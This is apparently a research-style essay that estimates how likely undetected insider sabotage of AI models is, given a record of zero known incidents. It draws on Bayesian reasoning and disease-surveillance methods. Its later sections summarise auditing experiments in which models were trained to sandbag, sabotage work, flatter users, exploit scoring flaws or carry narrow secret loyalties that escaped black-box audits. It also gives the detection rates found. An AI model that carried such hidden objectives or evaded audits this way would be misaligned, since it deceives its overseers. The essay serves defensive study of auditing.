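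That is a steep fall for so little data, since at the old risk 167 patients would have had no reactions 78% of the time. It happens because, under the prior, very low risks are most likely but there is a small chance of much higher ones. Those higher risks account for most of the mean, and a clean record makes them implausible. The prior also has a weight of only 28 patients, so 167 new ones easily outweigh it. An informative prior isn't necessarily sound, and its weight needs as much justification as its mean.

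### When caution backfires

Winkler and colleagues also warn against choosing high figures to be safe. They became interested in the problem when Smith's newborn daughter, Casey, tested positive for a rare metabolic disorder. The test had given about 13,000 correct negative results and no positives before hers, so the rule of three put the false-positive rate at no more than 3/13,000. Using that upper limit sounds cautious, but a higher false-positive rate makes a positive result weaker evidence of the disorder. Casey's chance of having the disorder came out at about 2% with that limit, compared with about 5% with a prior based on what medical experts knew about the test. A doctor who used the "conservative" figure would have underestimated the danger to her.

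The same thing could happen to an AI company that checks its models for backdoors. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one model in 1,000 has a backdoor, and that the company's tool detects every real backdoor and has raised no false alarms on 300 clean models. The tool now flags a model. If the company assumes a false-alarm rate of 1%, the upper bound from the rule of three, the chance that the flagged model has a backdoor is about 9%. With Laplace's estimate of 1 in 302, the chance is about 23%, so assuming the higher false-alarm rate, which looks more careful, would make the alarm easier to dismiss.

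### A gamma prior for the sabotage rate

The most convenient prior for a rate per person-year is a gamma distribution. It has two parameters, a shape *a* and a weight *b* in person-years. It describes roughly what someone would believe after seeing *a* acts of sabotage in *b* person-years, and its mean is *a*/*b*. Observing another *T* person-years without sabotage leaves *a* unchanged and adds *T* to *b*, so the new mean is *a*/(*b* + *T*).

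With a shape of 0.5 and a weight of 5,000 person-years, the mean is 0.5/5,000, or 1 act per 10,000 person-years. A shape below 1 means that very low rates are the most plausible but much higher ones are possible. Here, the rate has an even chance of being below about 0.45 per 10,000 person-years and a 5% chance of being above 3.8.

With this prior, the illustrative record's five years without sabotage add 5,000 person-years and halve the mean to 0.5 acts per 10,000 person-years. The upper limit falls from 3.8 to 1.9. For the 1,000 insiders, the chance of at least one act in the next year drops from 8.7% to 4.7%.

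The result depends heavily on what a person expected before seeing the record. The table compares three people with different expectations and keeps the shape at 0.5 for all of them. Rates are per 10,000 person-years.

| Expected rate before | Weight of the prior (person-years) | Expected rate after | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 500 | 0.91 | 91% |
| 1 | 5,000 | 0.50 | 50% |
| 0.1 | 50,000 | 0.09 | 9% |

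A record of zero incidents should greatly lower the estimate of someone who thought sabotage was common, but barely change that of someone who already thought it was very rare. Their estimates start a hundredfold apart and end tenfold apart. The record is therefore good evidence that sabotage is not common, but it cannot show whether it is rare or extremely rare.

The obvious source for the prior is evidence about insiders in other kinds of organisation, but the prior has to be separate from the AI companies' own record. *Estimating the Probability of Rare Events* (Quigley and Revie, 2011) notes that an expert should form a prior without knowing the data that will later update it. Most people who think about AI security already know that few cases have come to light, so their sense that the risk is low may come partly from that. If they then lower their estimate because of the record, they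 count the same evidence twice.

### When insiders differ or act together

These calculations all treat person-years as interchangeable and independent, but insiders differ in what they can access and how much reason they have to misuse it.

The bound on a group's average rate holds despite such differences, as long as people act independently, but it may no longer hold if the group changes. Suppose that only 50 of the 1,000 illustrative insiders control post-training data, and that nearly all the risk comes from them. Their exposure is 250 person-years, so the bound on their rate is 0.012 acts per person-year, twenty times the figure for the whole group. If the company hires another 150 people for the same work, its total number of insiders rises by only 15%, but the upper bound on the expected number of acts next year rises from 0.6 to 2.4.

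Length of service also matters. If resentment usually takes a few years to build, or a foreign intelligence service tells its recruits to wait, a first year without sabotage among 5,000 new hires is almost no evidence about the risk. The leading AI companies' record is weaker evidence for this reason, since most of their staff are recent hires.

Acts can also come in clusters. One reader of Cook's article noted that if a page with one typo tends to have several, a given number of clean pages is weaker evidence than it seems. In the ByteDance case, by Tian Keyu's own account, a single grievance led to about five acts. A round of layoffs could anger several people in the same month, and a state that recruited one engineer might then recruit others.

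If each trigger leads to five acts on average, a record with no incidents is evidence that there were few triggers, and the rule of three applies to triggers rather than acts. It gives an upper bound of 0.0006 triggers per person-year, and therefore 0.003 acts per person-year. For estimating the number of acts, the illustrative 5,000 person-years amount to an effective exposure of only 1,000. With the gamma prior above, which began at 1 act per 10,000 person-years, the estimate would fall only to 0.83 per 10,000, rather than 0.5.

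Clustering leaves the upper bound on the chance of at least one act next year at 45%. But at that bound, it raises the expected number of acts from 0.6 to 3, because acts would tend to happen in groups.

When a trigger affects a whole company, the number of staff overstates the evidence. Suppose the 1,000 insiders have been through two rounds of layoffs without any sabotage, and that whether a round leads to sabotage depends mainly on how badly managers handle it. There have then been two trials, not 1,000. The rule of three fails for so few trials, giving an upper bound of 150%. The exact formula puts the upper bound on the chance of sabotage per round at 1 − 0.05^(1/2), or 78%. If no foreign state has yet made a serious effort to recruit these insiders, there have been no trials of recruitment, and five years without an incident put no limit on how many of them would agree.

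## What zero incidents show when some incidents are missed

Some acts of sabotage stay hidden, so a record of zero incidents is weaker evidence than it would be if every act were detected. The lower the probability d that an act is detected, the weaker the evidence.

### When absence of evidence is evidence of absence

Whether absence of evidence that something happened is evidence that it didn't depends on how likely the evidence would have been to turn up if the thing had happened.

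Suppose a security chief thinks there is a 20% chance that a particular engineer planted a backdoor last year, which means odds of 1 to 4. If the engineer did not, there is nothing to find, and the chance of hearing nothing is 1 (leaving aside false alarms). If the engineer did, the chance of hearing nothing is 1 − d. The likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the evidence is under one hypothesis than under the other, is therefore 1 − d. Bayes' theorem multiplies the old odds by this ratio:

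odds after hearing nothing = odds before × (1 − d)

If d is 0.9, the odds fall to 1 to 40, or a probability of about 2%. If d is 0.2, they fall only to 1 to 5, or about 17%. If d is zero, they do not change. Observing no incidents is therefore some evidence that none occurred, unless detection was impossible, but that evidence may be too weak to matter much.

The slogan is popular in medicine because doctors often forget how weak a search was. *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence* (Altman and Bland, 1995) describes a trial that compared a drug with an injection treatment for bleeding veins. The researchers had calculated that they needed 1,800 patients, but they studied only 100. If one treatment had been better by a worthwhile amount, the trial had a 5% chance of producing a statistically significant result. The result was not significant, and the researchers concluded that the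 treatments were equally effective. But by the usual convention, a trial of two equally good treatments also has a 5% chance of a significant result. A non-significant result was therefore just as likely if one treatment was better by that amount as if the two were equally good, so by itself it was not evidence for either.

Altman and Bland also mention 24 trials of clot-dissolving drugs after heart attacks. Together, the trials showed that the drugs cut deaths by 22%, but only five were statistically significant on their own, so doctors were slow to appreciate the treatment. When someone reports that there is no evidence of a danger, Altman and Bland recommend first asking whether there is any information at all, which for sabotage means asking whether anyone looked for it.

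Brewer, in *When Should Absence of Evidence Be Evidence of Absence*, criticises the view that missing evidence counts only when people strongly expected to find it. Scientists who study the distant past often argue from missing evidence, although they seldom expect to find much. Brewer thinks they are justified because such arguments give them a framework for investigating related hypotheses. The odds formula doesn't require a strong expectation, since a clean record is weak evidence even when d is 0.2. Brewer's suggestion still suits sabotage well, because the most useful response to a clean record is to investigate the related hypothesis that somebody would have noticed sabotage.

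### The upper bound when some acts stay hidden

The same correction applies to the sabotage rate. Suppose insiders commit λ acts per person-year over n person-years, and each act independently has a chance d of becoming known. The expected number of known acts is then λnd. With none on record, the rule of three limits that number to about 3, which gives the upper bound:

λ = 3/(nd)

In the example of 1,000 people with access for five years, if d is 0.2, the 5,000 person-years count as 1,000. The upper bound then rises from 0.0006 to 0.003 acts per person-year. At that rate, the group would have committed 15 acts on average, with a one in twenty chance that none had become known.

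| Detection probability | Person-years that count | Upper bound per 10,000 person-years | Average number of acts in five years at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,000 | 6 | 3 |
| 0.5 | 2,500 | 12 | 6 |
| 0.2 | 1,000 | 30 | 15 |
| 0.1 | 500 | 60 | 30 |
| 0.01 | 50 | 600 | 300 |

Every row of the table fits the clean record equally well. The record limits only the product of the sabotage rate and d, so it cannot distinguish a company with few saboteurs from one with many saboteurs and poor detection. A company that never checked anything could record no incidents indefinitely, whatever its sabotage rate. More years without an incident would lower the limit on the product, but they would not separate the sabotage rate from d.

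Doubling either the detection probability d or the exposure halves the bound. Exposure takes years to accumulate, but a company could raise d sooner by auditing the models and training data it has kept. If such an audit raised d for past acts from 0.2 to 0.4 and found no sabotage, the bound would fall from 30 to 15 per 10,000 person-years.

Wildlife biologists have worked on this problem because wind turbines kill birds and bats, and searchers miss many of the carcasses. *Evidence of Absence software* (Dalthorp, Huso and colleagues, 2014) presents a program that estimates the largest credible number of deaths when searchers have found few carcasses or none. *Wind energy development* (Huso, Dalthorp and colleagues, 2016) gives an example in which a company must show with 90% assurance that its turbines killed no more than five animals of a protected species. The searchers had a 30% chance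 of finding each carcass and found none.

If every number of deaths was equally likely beforehand, the probability of five or fewer is 1 − 0.7^6, or about 88%. The company just misses its target and needs a better search. Under the same assumption, the probability of no more than five acts of sabotage would be 74% if d were 0.2, and only 47% if d were 0.1.

### How far the best estimate falls

Treating every number of acts as equally plausible is a pessimistic starting point for sabotage. With perfect detection, the illustrative record halved the gamma prior's expected rate from 1 act per 10,000 person-years to 0.5. With a detection probability d of 0.2, the record adds only 1,000 person-years to the prior's weight of 5,000, so the expected rate falls only to 0.5/6,000, or 0.83 per 10,000.

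If some acts are missed, someone may already have tampered with a model without anyone knowing. Before we consider the record, the chance of at least one act in 5,000 person-years is 1 − (5,000/10,000)^0.5, or 29%. After five years without a known incident, it falls to 1 − (6,000/10,000)^0.5, or 22.5%. With perfect detection, it would fall to zero.

The result still depends heavily on the prior. The next table keeps d at 0.2, uses the same three priors, and gives rates per 10,000 person-years.

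| Expected rate before | Expected rate after | Chance of past sabotage before | Chance of past sabotage after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.3 | 70% | 48% |
| 1 | 0.83 | 29% | 22.5% |
| 0.1 | 0.098 | 4.7% | 3.7% |

Someone who initially thought sabotage was common should still think there is about an even chance that the group contains an undiscovered saboteur. With perfect detection, that person's expected rate would have fallen to 0.91 instead of 3.3. Poor detection therefore does the most to preserve disagreement between optimists and pessimists, because seeing no incidents lowers the pessimists' estimates less when incidents can be missed.

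### When nobody knows the detection probability

So far d has been a known number, but no AI company has published a value for its own staff. Suppose a company's security team thinks its checks are equally likely to catch 5% or 35% of acts, so the average d is still 0.2. Under the middle prior, the expected rate after five clean years is 0.85 per 10,000 person-years, close to the 0.83 for a d known to be 0.2.

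The upper bound changes much more. The team averages the chance of detecting no sabotage over the two possibilities, then finds the sabotage rate at which that average is 5%. This rate is about 92 per 10,000 person-years, three times the bound of 30 for a known d. At that rate, checks that catch 35% of acts would almost certainly have caught some, but checks that catch 5% would still have a one in ten chance of missing them all.

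Suppose there is a 10% chance that the checks cannot detect a certain kind of tampering at all, such as a well-hidden secret loyalty. Then the overall chance of observing no incidents is at least 10%, however common that tampering is. A 95% upper bound on the rate requires that chance to fall to 5%, so observing no incidents can never provide one, no matter how long the record is. Any limit on the rate has to come from other evidence, such as what is known about insiders elsewhere.

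*Estimating wind-turbine-caused bird and bat fatality when zero carcasses are observed* (Huso, Dalthorp and colleagues, 2015) examines when such uncertainty matters. If searchers had less than about a 15% chance of finding a carcass, the upper bound clearly depended on the choice of prior and on how precisely the biologists knew that chance. Above about 45%, neither made much difference. These thresholds come from carcass searches and may not apply exactly to sabotage, but they suggest that an analyst who thinks d is around 0.1 should distrust any precise-looking bound.

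Finding no incidents is also evidence about how good the checks are. Someone who started with the highest of the three priors should raise the probability that the checks are the weaker ones from 50% to 63% after five years with no detected incidents, because strong checks would probably have found something. With the middle prior, the probability rises only to 53%.

When one person tampers repeatedly, the chance of discovering any of it may be no higher than for a single act. If each of five acts had an independent 20% chance of discovery, the chance of discovering at least one would be 1 − 0.8^5, or 67%. But a saboteur who has found a method that works will probably use it again. If the five acts are then either all discovered or all missed, the chance stays at 20%.

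### The steps between an act and its disclosure

A single figure for d combines several steps. Someone has to notice an effect or a suspicious change, someone has to recognise it as deliberate, and, for the public to learn of it, someone has to disclose it. Suppose the chances of these steps are 0.5, 0.5 and 0.4, each given that the earlier steps have happened. These numbers are invented, and no one outside the companies knows how often they disclose sabotage.

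The company's security team knows about an act after the first two steps, so its d is 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25. The public's d is 0.25 × 0.4, or 0.1. Five years without a known incident are therefore stronger evidence for the team than for the public. The table shows this for the illustrative group and the middle prior.

| Observer | d | Person-years that count | Upper bound per 10,000 person-years | Chance of past sabotage |
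|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security team | 0.25 | 1,250 | 24 | 21% |
| Public | 0.1 | 500 | 60 | 26% |

If a company announced that its team had looked for sabotage and found none, people who believed the announcement would have the same evidence as the team. That evidence is modest, and getting better evidence than the team has would require an outside audit.

In the known cases, the process of noticing and explaining incidents broke down at different steps. At ByteDance, engineers quickly noticed that training runs were failing but were slow to recognise sabotage. At xAI, users saw Grok's strange answers themselves and relied on the company only to explain them.

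A backdoor would probably be harder to notice than the ByteDance sabotage, but harder to dismiss as a bug once noticed. If the three chances for a backdoor were 0.05, 0.8 and 0.4 (also invented), d would be 0.04 for the security team and 0.016 for the public. For the public, 5,000 person-years without a known backdoor would count as only 80.

The chances of success at each step multiply, so doing one step very well can't make up for neglecting another. *Calculations of overall probability of detection g at Foote Creek Rim* (Huso, Dalthorp and colleagues, 2015) gives an example from a wind farm in Wyoming. In trials, searchers found 92% of the large birds, and an estimated 90% of carcasses lasted until the next search. But the searchers visited only half the turbines and didn't go far enough out to reach every carcass, so only about 40% of the dead birds would fall in the area they searched.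 Overall, they had about a one in three chance of finding any given dead bird.

Perfect searchers would have raised that chance only to 36%, whereas covering all the ground would have raised it to 83%. Similarly, an AI company that ran a very good backdoor-detection tool on only a few of its models would gain little from improving the tool.

Even a huge number of checks can provide little evidence if the steps in each check are unlikely to succeed. In *Combining information from surveys of several species*, Wahlström, Isomursu and colleagues (2011) studied whether the fox tapeworm, a parasite that can kill people, was present in Sweden, Finland and mainland Norway. Meat inspectors had examined the livers of about 88,000 Swedish pigs over ten years without finding it. But the inspectors had never seen the damage it causes. Wahlström and colleagues estimated a chance of about 0.1 that they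 would spot it, 0.2 that they would send a sample to a laboratory, and about 0.4 that the laboratory would identify the parasite.

Together, these steps gave a detection probability of about 0.007, so the 88,000 inspections provided about as much evidence as 600 perfect ones. Wahlström and colleagues estimated that training the inspectors in what to look for and running a genetic test on every suspicious sample could raise the probability to 0.4 with the same number of pigs.

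People also become less watchful when nothing happens. *Comparative assessment of passive surveillance in disease-free and endemic situation* (Hadorn, Seric Haracic and Stärk, 2008) compared how farmers and vets in two countries would respond to the type of brucellosis that makes sheep and goats miscarry. Switzerland had not had a case since 1985. Hadorn and colleagues judged that a Swiss farmer who saw several miscarriages had a 20% chance of calling a vet, who then had a 50% chance of taking samples. In Bosnia and Herzegovina, where the disease was common, they put the chances at 50% and 65%. With a laboratory test that detects 95% of infections, the overall chance of detection was about 10% in Switzerland and 31% in Bosnia and Herzegovina.

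These figures are expert judgments rather than measurements. They apply only to flocks with more than one miscarriage, because Hadorn and colleagues assumed that a farmer would ignore a single one. Four in five Swiss flocks had fewer than 20 animals and would probably never have a second miscarriage, so infections in them would go undetected.

The same thing could easily happen at an AI company. An engineer who has never heard of a case of sabotage will assume a strange crash is a bug, and will usually be right. A long clean record can therefore lower d, which makes the next clean year weaker evidence than the last.

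Repeating a check also adds less than one might expect. Wind-farm searchers find the most visible carcasses first, so the ones left for the next search are harder to see. Auditors who miss a backdoor once will probably miss it again with the same tool. Two audits that each find half of all backdoors may therefore together find far fewer than the three-quarters they would find if their misses were independent.

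### Sabotage that has not come to light yet

An act of sabotage that somebody will eventually discover may still be hidden today. Suppose each hidden act has a constant discovery rate of h per year, so the average delay before discovery is 1/h years. After s years, a share e^(−hs) of the acts is still hidden.

If exposure has grown at a continuous rate g, there were only e^(−gs) times as many acts s years ago as there are now. Averaging over all past acts, the share still hidden is g/(g + h). The rest have come to light:

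share found by now = h/(g + h)

If exposure doubles every year, g is ln 2, or 0.69. With an average delay of three years, h is 0.33, and the share found is 0.33/(0.69 + 0.33), or about a third. The other two-thirds of past acts would still be undiscovered, even though someone will eventually find every one. The share found would be 59% with an average delay of one year and 13% with ten years.

Anthropic's headcount grew more than fivefold between the end of 2024 and September 2026, which is faster than doubling every year. If the number of people with relevant access grew at the same pace, and if we assume an average delay of three years between an act and its discovery, only about a quarter of past acts would have been discovered so far.

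The formula assumes that growth has gone on for a long time. For a fixed group, the share of acts found depends on how long the group has had access. In the illustration, 1,000 people have had access for five years, so with an average delay of three years, about 51% of acts would have been found. If 5,000 people had each had access for one year, the share would be only 15%.

The value of d has to account for both delay and the possibility that an act is never found. If the public eventually learns of one act in ten, and a third of those have become known so far, d is about 0.03. The illustrative 5,000 person-years would then count as about 160, and the upper bound would be about 185 acts per 10,000 person-years, about thirty times the bound with perfect detection.

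The absence of known incidents is better evidence about earlier years than about recent ones. If discovery takes three years on average, an act of sabotage that will eventually be discovered has an 81% chance of having been found after five years, but only a 28% chance after one. A company with no known sabotage can therefore be more confident about the models it trained when it was small than about those it trained last year, when it had many more insiders.

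Rapid growth also makes sabotage look quicker to find than it is. The count can include recent acts only if somebody found them quickly. If exposure doubles every year and the true average delay is three years, the average delay among the acts found so far will be just under one year. An analyst who used the known cases to estimate the delay would get about a third of the true figure and would overestimate the share of sabotage already found.

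The assumption of a constant chance of discovery is probably too generous. At the Wyoming wind farm, only 57% of the carcasses in the trials were still there after 28 days. Evidence of sabotage disappears too, as companies delete old logs, retire models and lose the staff who remember an odd training run. If nobody finds an act of sabotage in its first few years, the chance of finding it later may be small. But the chance could also rise, because better auditing tools could expose old backdoors in models that companies have kept.

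### How vets show that a country is free of disease

Veterinary authorities have a formal method for drawing conclusions from negative results. A country that wants to protect its trade in animals may have to show that it is free of an infection. It cannot prove this with certainty, as *Evaluation of the application of Slovenia* acknowledges for scrapie, a brain disease of sheep and goats. The authorities therefore choose a level of infection, called the design prevalence, and calculate how likely they would have been to detect the infection if it were present at that level.

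Meletis, Conrady and colleagues (2024), in *Review state-of-the-art of output-based methodological approaches*, give the basic formula. If a share p* of animals is infected, the test detects an infected animal with probability Se (its sensitivity), and the authorities test n animals, the chance of at least one positive result is:

1 − (1 − p* × Se)^n

Se in this formula corresponds to d in the sabotage case. Reversing the same calculation gives the upper bound of 3/(nd), by starting with the probability of detecting no incidents and solving for the rate.

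Real surveillance is more complicated, because farmers, slaughterhouses and laboratories each see different animals. Martin, Cameron and Greiner (2007), in *Demonstrating freedom from disease using multiple complex data sources*, developed a way to combine them. They draw a scenario tree for each source of evidence. Its branches divide the animals into groups with different risks and then follow an infected animal through each step at which somebody could detect or miss the infection. Multiplying along the branches gives the chance that the source would have detected the infection. The method then combines the sources, allowing for any overlap between them, and uses Bayes' theorem to calculate the probability that the country is free:

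probability of freedom = (1 − prior) / (1 − prior × sensitivity)

Here, the prior is the probability that the country was infected, and the sensitivity describes the whole surveillance system. The calculation can be repeated each year, adding the chance that the infection has arrived since the previous year.

An AI company could draw similar trees by grouping its staff according to what they can change, then tracing a hypothetical act of sabotage through code review, data checks, model audits and tips from colleagues. Suppose the company in the illustration wants to rule out a rate of one act per 1,000 person-years and begins with a 50% probability that sabotage is that common. After five years without a detected incident, the probability that sabotage is not that common rises from 50% to 73% if d is 0.2, and to 99% if detection is perfect. If the company instead wants to rule out one act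 per 10,000 person-years, the probability rises to only 52% with a d of 0.2.

Estimates for the fox tapeworm depend heavily on the design prevalence, the share of infected foxes that surveillance is meant to detect. Using the method of Martin, Cameron and Greiner, Wahlström and colleagues calculated a 99% probability that fewer than 1% of Sweden's foxes were infected at the end of 2009. When they lowered the design prevalence from 1% to 0.05%, the probability fell to 54% for Sweden and 35% for Norway, below the 50% at which Norway's calculation had started. Every year, the model added a chance that infected dogs had brought the parasite in, and Norway's surveillance was too weak at that level to offset it. AI companies that hire thousands of people a year have a similar problem, since each new group of staff may include a saboteur and has no track record yet.

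In February 2011, about a year after the period covered by the calculation, Swedish scientists identified the parasite in a fox. *Investigations and actions taken during 2011 due to the first finding* (Wahlström, Lindberg and colleagues, 2012) reports that the routine programme had tested more than 2,900 foxes before that first case. An intensive search then found three infected foxes among 2,985, a prevalence of about 0.1%. At that prevalence, about 3,000 foxes would have to be tested with a perfect test for a 95% chance of finding the parasite.

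The parasite may have arrived recently, perhaps in an illegally imported dog, or it may have been there for years. Either way, the finding was compatible with the 99% figure, which concerned only a prevalence of 1% or more. But it would have badly surprised anyone who had taken "free" literally. An AI company that says it has ruled out sabotage should state the rate it has ruled out.

### Why the method needs a measured test

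The disease calculation is only as accurate as its figure for the test's sensitivity, which negative results cannot supply. Meletis and colleagues point out that if a country is free of an infection, its surveillance data contain no infected animals, so the data cannot show how often the test misses one. More elaborate statistical models do not help, because without positive cases their estimates of sensitivity only repeat the analyst's assumptions.

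A wrong assumption about sensitivity may also go unnoticed, because one missed infection is compatible with any sensitivity below 100%. Likewise, one missed backdoor would prove only that a company's checks are imperfect, which was already known.

For foxes, researchers had measured how often a test for traces of the parasite in droppings detects an infection. Of 87 wild foxes tested, 55 were infected according to a reference method that counts the worms, and the droppings test detected 84% of those. It detected 93% of the foxes with heavy infections but only 40% of those with 20 worms or fewer, so its sensitivity depended on how severe the infections were. Similarly, a company that measures d with crude backdoors could overestimate it if real saboteurs plant subtle ones.

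For rodents, Wahlström and colleagues had to make more of a guess. Experienced biologists dissected the Finnish rodents, but amateurs dissected the Swedish ones, and the researchers assumed the amateurs were a tenth as good at spotting the parasite. On that assumption, the Swedish rodent survey had about a 20% chance each year of detecting it. If the amateurs had been as good as the Finnish biologists, the chance would have been 88% with the same rodents and the same negative results.

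The method is less reassuring for sabotage than for infection, for two reasons. An infection spreads, so authorities can argue that it would soon reach some minimum level if it were present, but a single backdoor may remain the only one and still do great harm. An insider, unlike a parasite in foxes, may also know exactly which checks a company runs and choose methods to evade them. If saboteurs pick methods that get past both code review and model audits, a scenario tree that treats the two checks as independent would overstate d.

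Vets can often use an estimate of a test's sensitivity from a country where the disease is common. AI companies have no comparable group of known saboteurs, and the ones they have caught were probably the easiest to catch. The wind-farm biologists have a more promising approach, which is to leave marked carcasses in the field and count how many the search teams find during their normal work. An AI company could similarly plant backdoors in some of its models and count how many its auditors find.

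## Experiments in which tampering is planted and auditors look for it

Several research groups have planted hidden behaviour in models and counted how often auditors found it. In most of these experiments, known as auditing games, one team alters a model and a second team, which isn't told what the change was, tries to find it. The share of changes the auditors find is an estimate of d for that kind of change and audit.

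Detection rates so far range from 0% to 100%. Auditors caught every model that made no effort to hide its behaviour, but they missed every model with a narrow secret loyalty unless they already knew who it was loyal to.

### One hidden objective and many auditors

In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue the hidden objective of exploiting flaws in how its answers were scored. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four teams of auditors discovered the objective. All four teams examined the same model, so this does not mean that d was 0.75. The result shows how much auditors differ when they face one piece of tampering, but it is weak evidence about how many different pieces a single team would find.

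People cannot play the same auditing game twice, since they know the answer after the first time. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) describes having AI agents play it repeatedly instead. A single agent found the hidden objective in 13% of attempts. Agents often fixated on an early guess, so the researchers ran many at once and pooled their findings, which raised the success rate to 42%. Four independent attempts would have given about a 43% chance of at least one success, so the gain from running many agents was fairly modest.

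The agents needed more than conversation to win. Anthropic found that the key tools were a search of the model's training data and interpretability tools, which examine the activity inside a model. The researchers had used this game to develop the agents, so the success rates may not carry over to other models.

### Audits that rely on conversation

An auditor with black-box access can send a model prompts and read its replies but cannot see its weights or training data. Sheshadri and colleagues prepared 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, to measure how much such an auditor could discover. One model flattered its users, for example, and another favoured Russia's interests in policy discussions. The models rarely admitted to these behaviours when asked.

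The auditor was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. It investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and ended every audit with ten guesses. An audit counted as a success if any guess was right.

An auditor using ordinary conversation succeeded in 35.5% of audits. The best tool, which used a second AI model to write many varied openings for the audited model to continue, raised the success rate to 58.0%. On the hardest group of models, the success rate averaged 22.2% across all tools, and no tool beat ordinary conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points. Tools that examined the models' internal activity helped the auditor with some easier models but made it slightly less successful on harder ones, partly because it wasted time on false leads.

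The averages combine very different detection rates for different behaviours. The auditor noticed a model's unusual concern for animals through conversation alone in 60 of 64 audits, but a habit of agreeing with mistaken users in only 17 of 64. In one group of models, it spotted a bias against AI regulation in 1 of 16 audits by conversation and in 15 of 16 with the best tool. A company would therefore need a separate value of d for each kind of tampering it worries about, and possibly for each tool.

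The test was easy in some ways, because the auditor had ten guesses and every model had something to find. But Haiku 4.5 also had a tight limit on how much it could write, and a stronger model or a person with more time would probably have found more.

Narrow secret loyalties were much harder to find. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) trained models of three sizes to favour a particular politician under narrow conditions. The models showed the loyalty in about 70% of conversations that met those conditions and behaved almost normally in the rest.

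The researchers tried five black-box methods, including asking the model outright and having it write both sides of a conversation. They collected 30 responses for each method and model. None of the responses revealed the secret loyalty when the auditor knew only that the model might have one, or when the auditor also knew the conditions under which it appeared. Once the auditor knew which politician to ask about, the most successful method revealed the loyalty in 17% of responses from one of the models, but many combinations of method and model still revealed nothing.

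The 17% is a share of responses, not of models. An auditor who sees five incriminating responses out of 30 has probably caught the model, so d for an auditor with the right suspect could be much higher than 0.17. The zeros also don't rule out a low success rate. For a model with no successes in 150 responses, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 2% per response. At that rate, an audit with thousands of responses would produce some evidence, though an auditor without a suspect might not recognise it.

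Banerjee's idea of testing for loyalty to each insider looks attractive because knowing whom to suspect helps so much. Lamerton and Roger tried a small version, comparing the real politician with four others, and the real one stood out, but they had also told the auditor the conditions under which the loyalty appeared. Without that information, an auditor would have to test every combination of person and condition, at about 20 automated audits each. For 2,000 insiders and a hypothetical 50 conditions, that comes to two million audits.

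### Models that hide and models that do not

Anthropic has tested the audit it runs before releasing a new model. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage the company's own work, for instance by deleting data or breaking code. They did not train the models to hide this. The saboteurs were models rather than people, but auditors would be looking for the same behaviour if an insider had planted it.

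An automated agent first ran about 2,100 test conversations. A researcher who does the same job in Anthropic's real audits then had two hours to judge the three saboteurs and two harmless models. The researcher classified all five correctly and put the chance of sabotage above 97% for each saboteur.

The automated agent would have caught only one of the three by itself. It nearly always flagged the incriminating conversations, but they didn't stand out in its overall summary and average scores, which covered thousands of others. A company that reads only the summary of an automated audit could therefore have a much lower d than one whose staff read the worst conversations.

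The UK AI Security Institute ran a contest in which one team tried to hide its tampering from the auditors. Some of the models had been altered to do worse on tests than they could have, which might lead a company to underestimate how dangerous a model was. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) reports that a team of three or four auditors spent 160 person-hours on five models and classified only one correctly. The auditors could read transcripts, try different prompts and examine the models' internal activity. They missed one of the two altered models and wrongly flagged all three harmless ones.

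The auditors then had another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models further. Training on a single worked example of a test question was enough to restore an altered model's full performance. But the same training sometimes improved the harmless models too, so the auditors still classified only two of the five correctly.

Taylor and colleagues note that their set-up resembles a malicious developer trying to fool evaluators, which makes it unusually relevant to insider sabotage. But the auditors' task may have been harder than in most real cases, because the opposing team could make the harmless models look suspicious by giving them odd behaviors.

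Neither contest was large enough to measure d well. Three successes out of three are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a d as low as 0.37. Taylor and colleagues decline to estimate a detection rate from ten models (five of them in a practice round) and one team of auditors.

### False alarms and backdoors of a new kind

A detection rate means little without a false-alarm rate, because an auditor who accuses every model will catch every saboteur. AuditBench contained no clean models, so it could not measure false alarms. In Lamerton and Roger's study, the five black-box methods produced no false hits on models that had not been trained in loyalty. But when an automated agent was given both the politician and the conditions, it elicited loyal-looking behaviour from the smallest of these models in 70% of audits, compared with 40% for the same model after loyalty training.

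The most extensive tests of false alarms come from TrojAI, a programme that began work in 2020 under IARPA, an agency that funds research for US intelligence services. Research teams built software to detect backdoors, and a government laboratory ran the software on clean and backdoored models that the teams had not seen. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes the results.

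The programme's main measure was the AUC, the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen backdoored model a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.0. Even with a good AUC, a company would still have to choose the score above which to flag a model, trading off missing some backdoors against wrongly flagging more clean models.

In a 2024 round on language models, the best detectors from four teams scored a perfect 1.0. *Trojan Detection Through Pattern Recognition for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the test set had only six clean models and six backdoored ones. Catching six out of six supports a d of only about 0.61 or more. The programme's final report also gives scores below 0.6 for what appears to be the same round, so the perfect scores deserve some caution.

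The testers then tried the four detectors on 12 models whose backdoors worked less reliably. Performance varied greatly, and in the worst case it fell to roughly the level of guessing. In an earlier round on models that answer questions, however, a similar change typically lowered the AUC by less than 0.05. An unreliable backdoor can still be useful to an insider if the model has many users, so a company that tests its detectors only on reliable backdoors could badly overestimate d.

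Detectors also tended to become too specialised. Reese and colleagues' evaluation team tested detectors from three image-recognition rounds on models from one another's rounds, and many that had done well in their own round did badly in the others. Some teams' later detectors worked better on unfamiliar models, but the problem persisted throughout the programme.

False alarms were also a problem. Clean models can learn misleading shortcuts, such as treating grass as a sign that a picture contains a cow, and detectors sometimes mistake these for backdoors. Investigators who spend months on such alarms may start to dismiss them, and so miss real sabotage that a detector has flagged.

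### What a company can see that outside auditors cannot

TrojAI's detectors worked only from finished models because the programme was designed for organisations that obtain models from someone else. An AI company also has the training data, the logs and the checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training.

Comparing checkpoints should help auditors a good deal. Reese and colleagues report that backdoors were significantly easier to detect when all the models in a round came from one known source model, because a detector could focus on what had changed. A company can likewise compare two checkpoints, provided the earlier one is clean.

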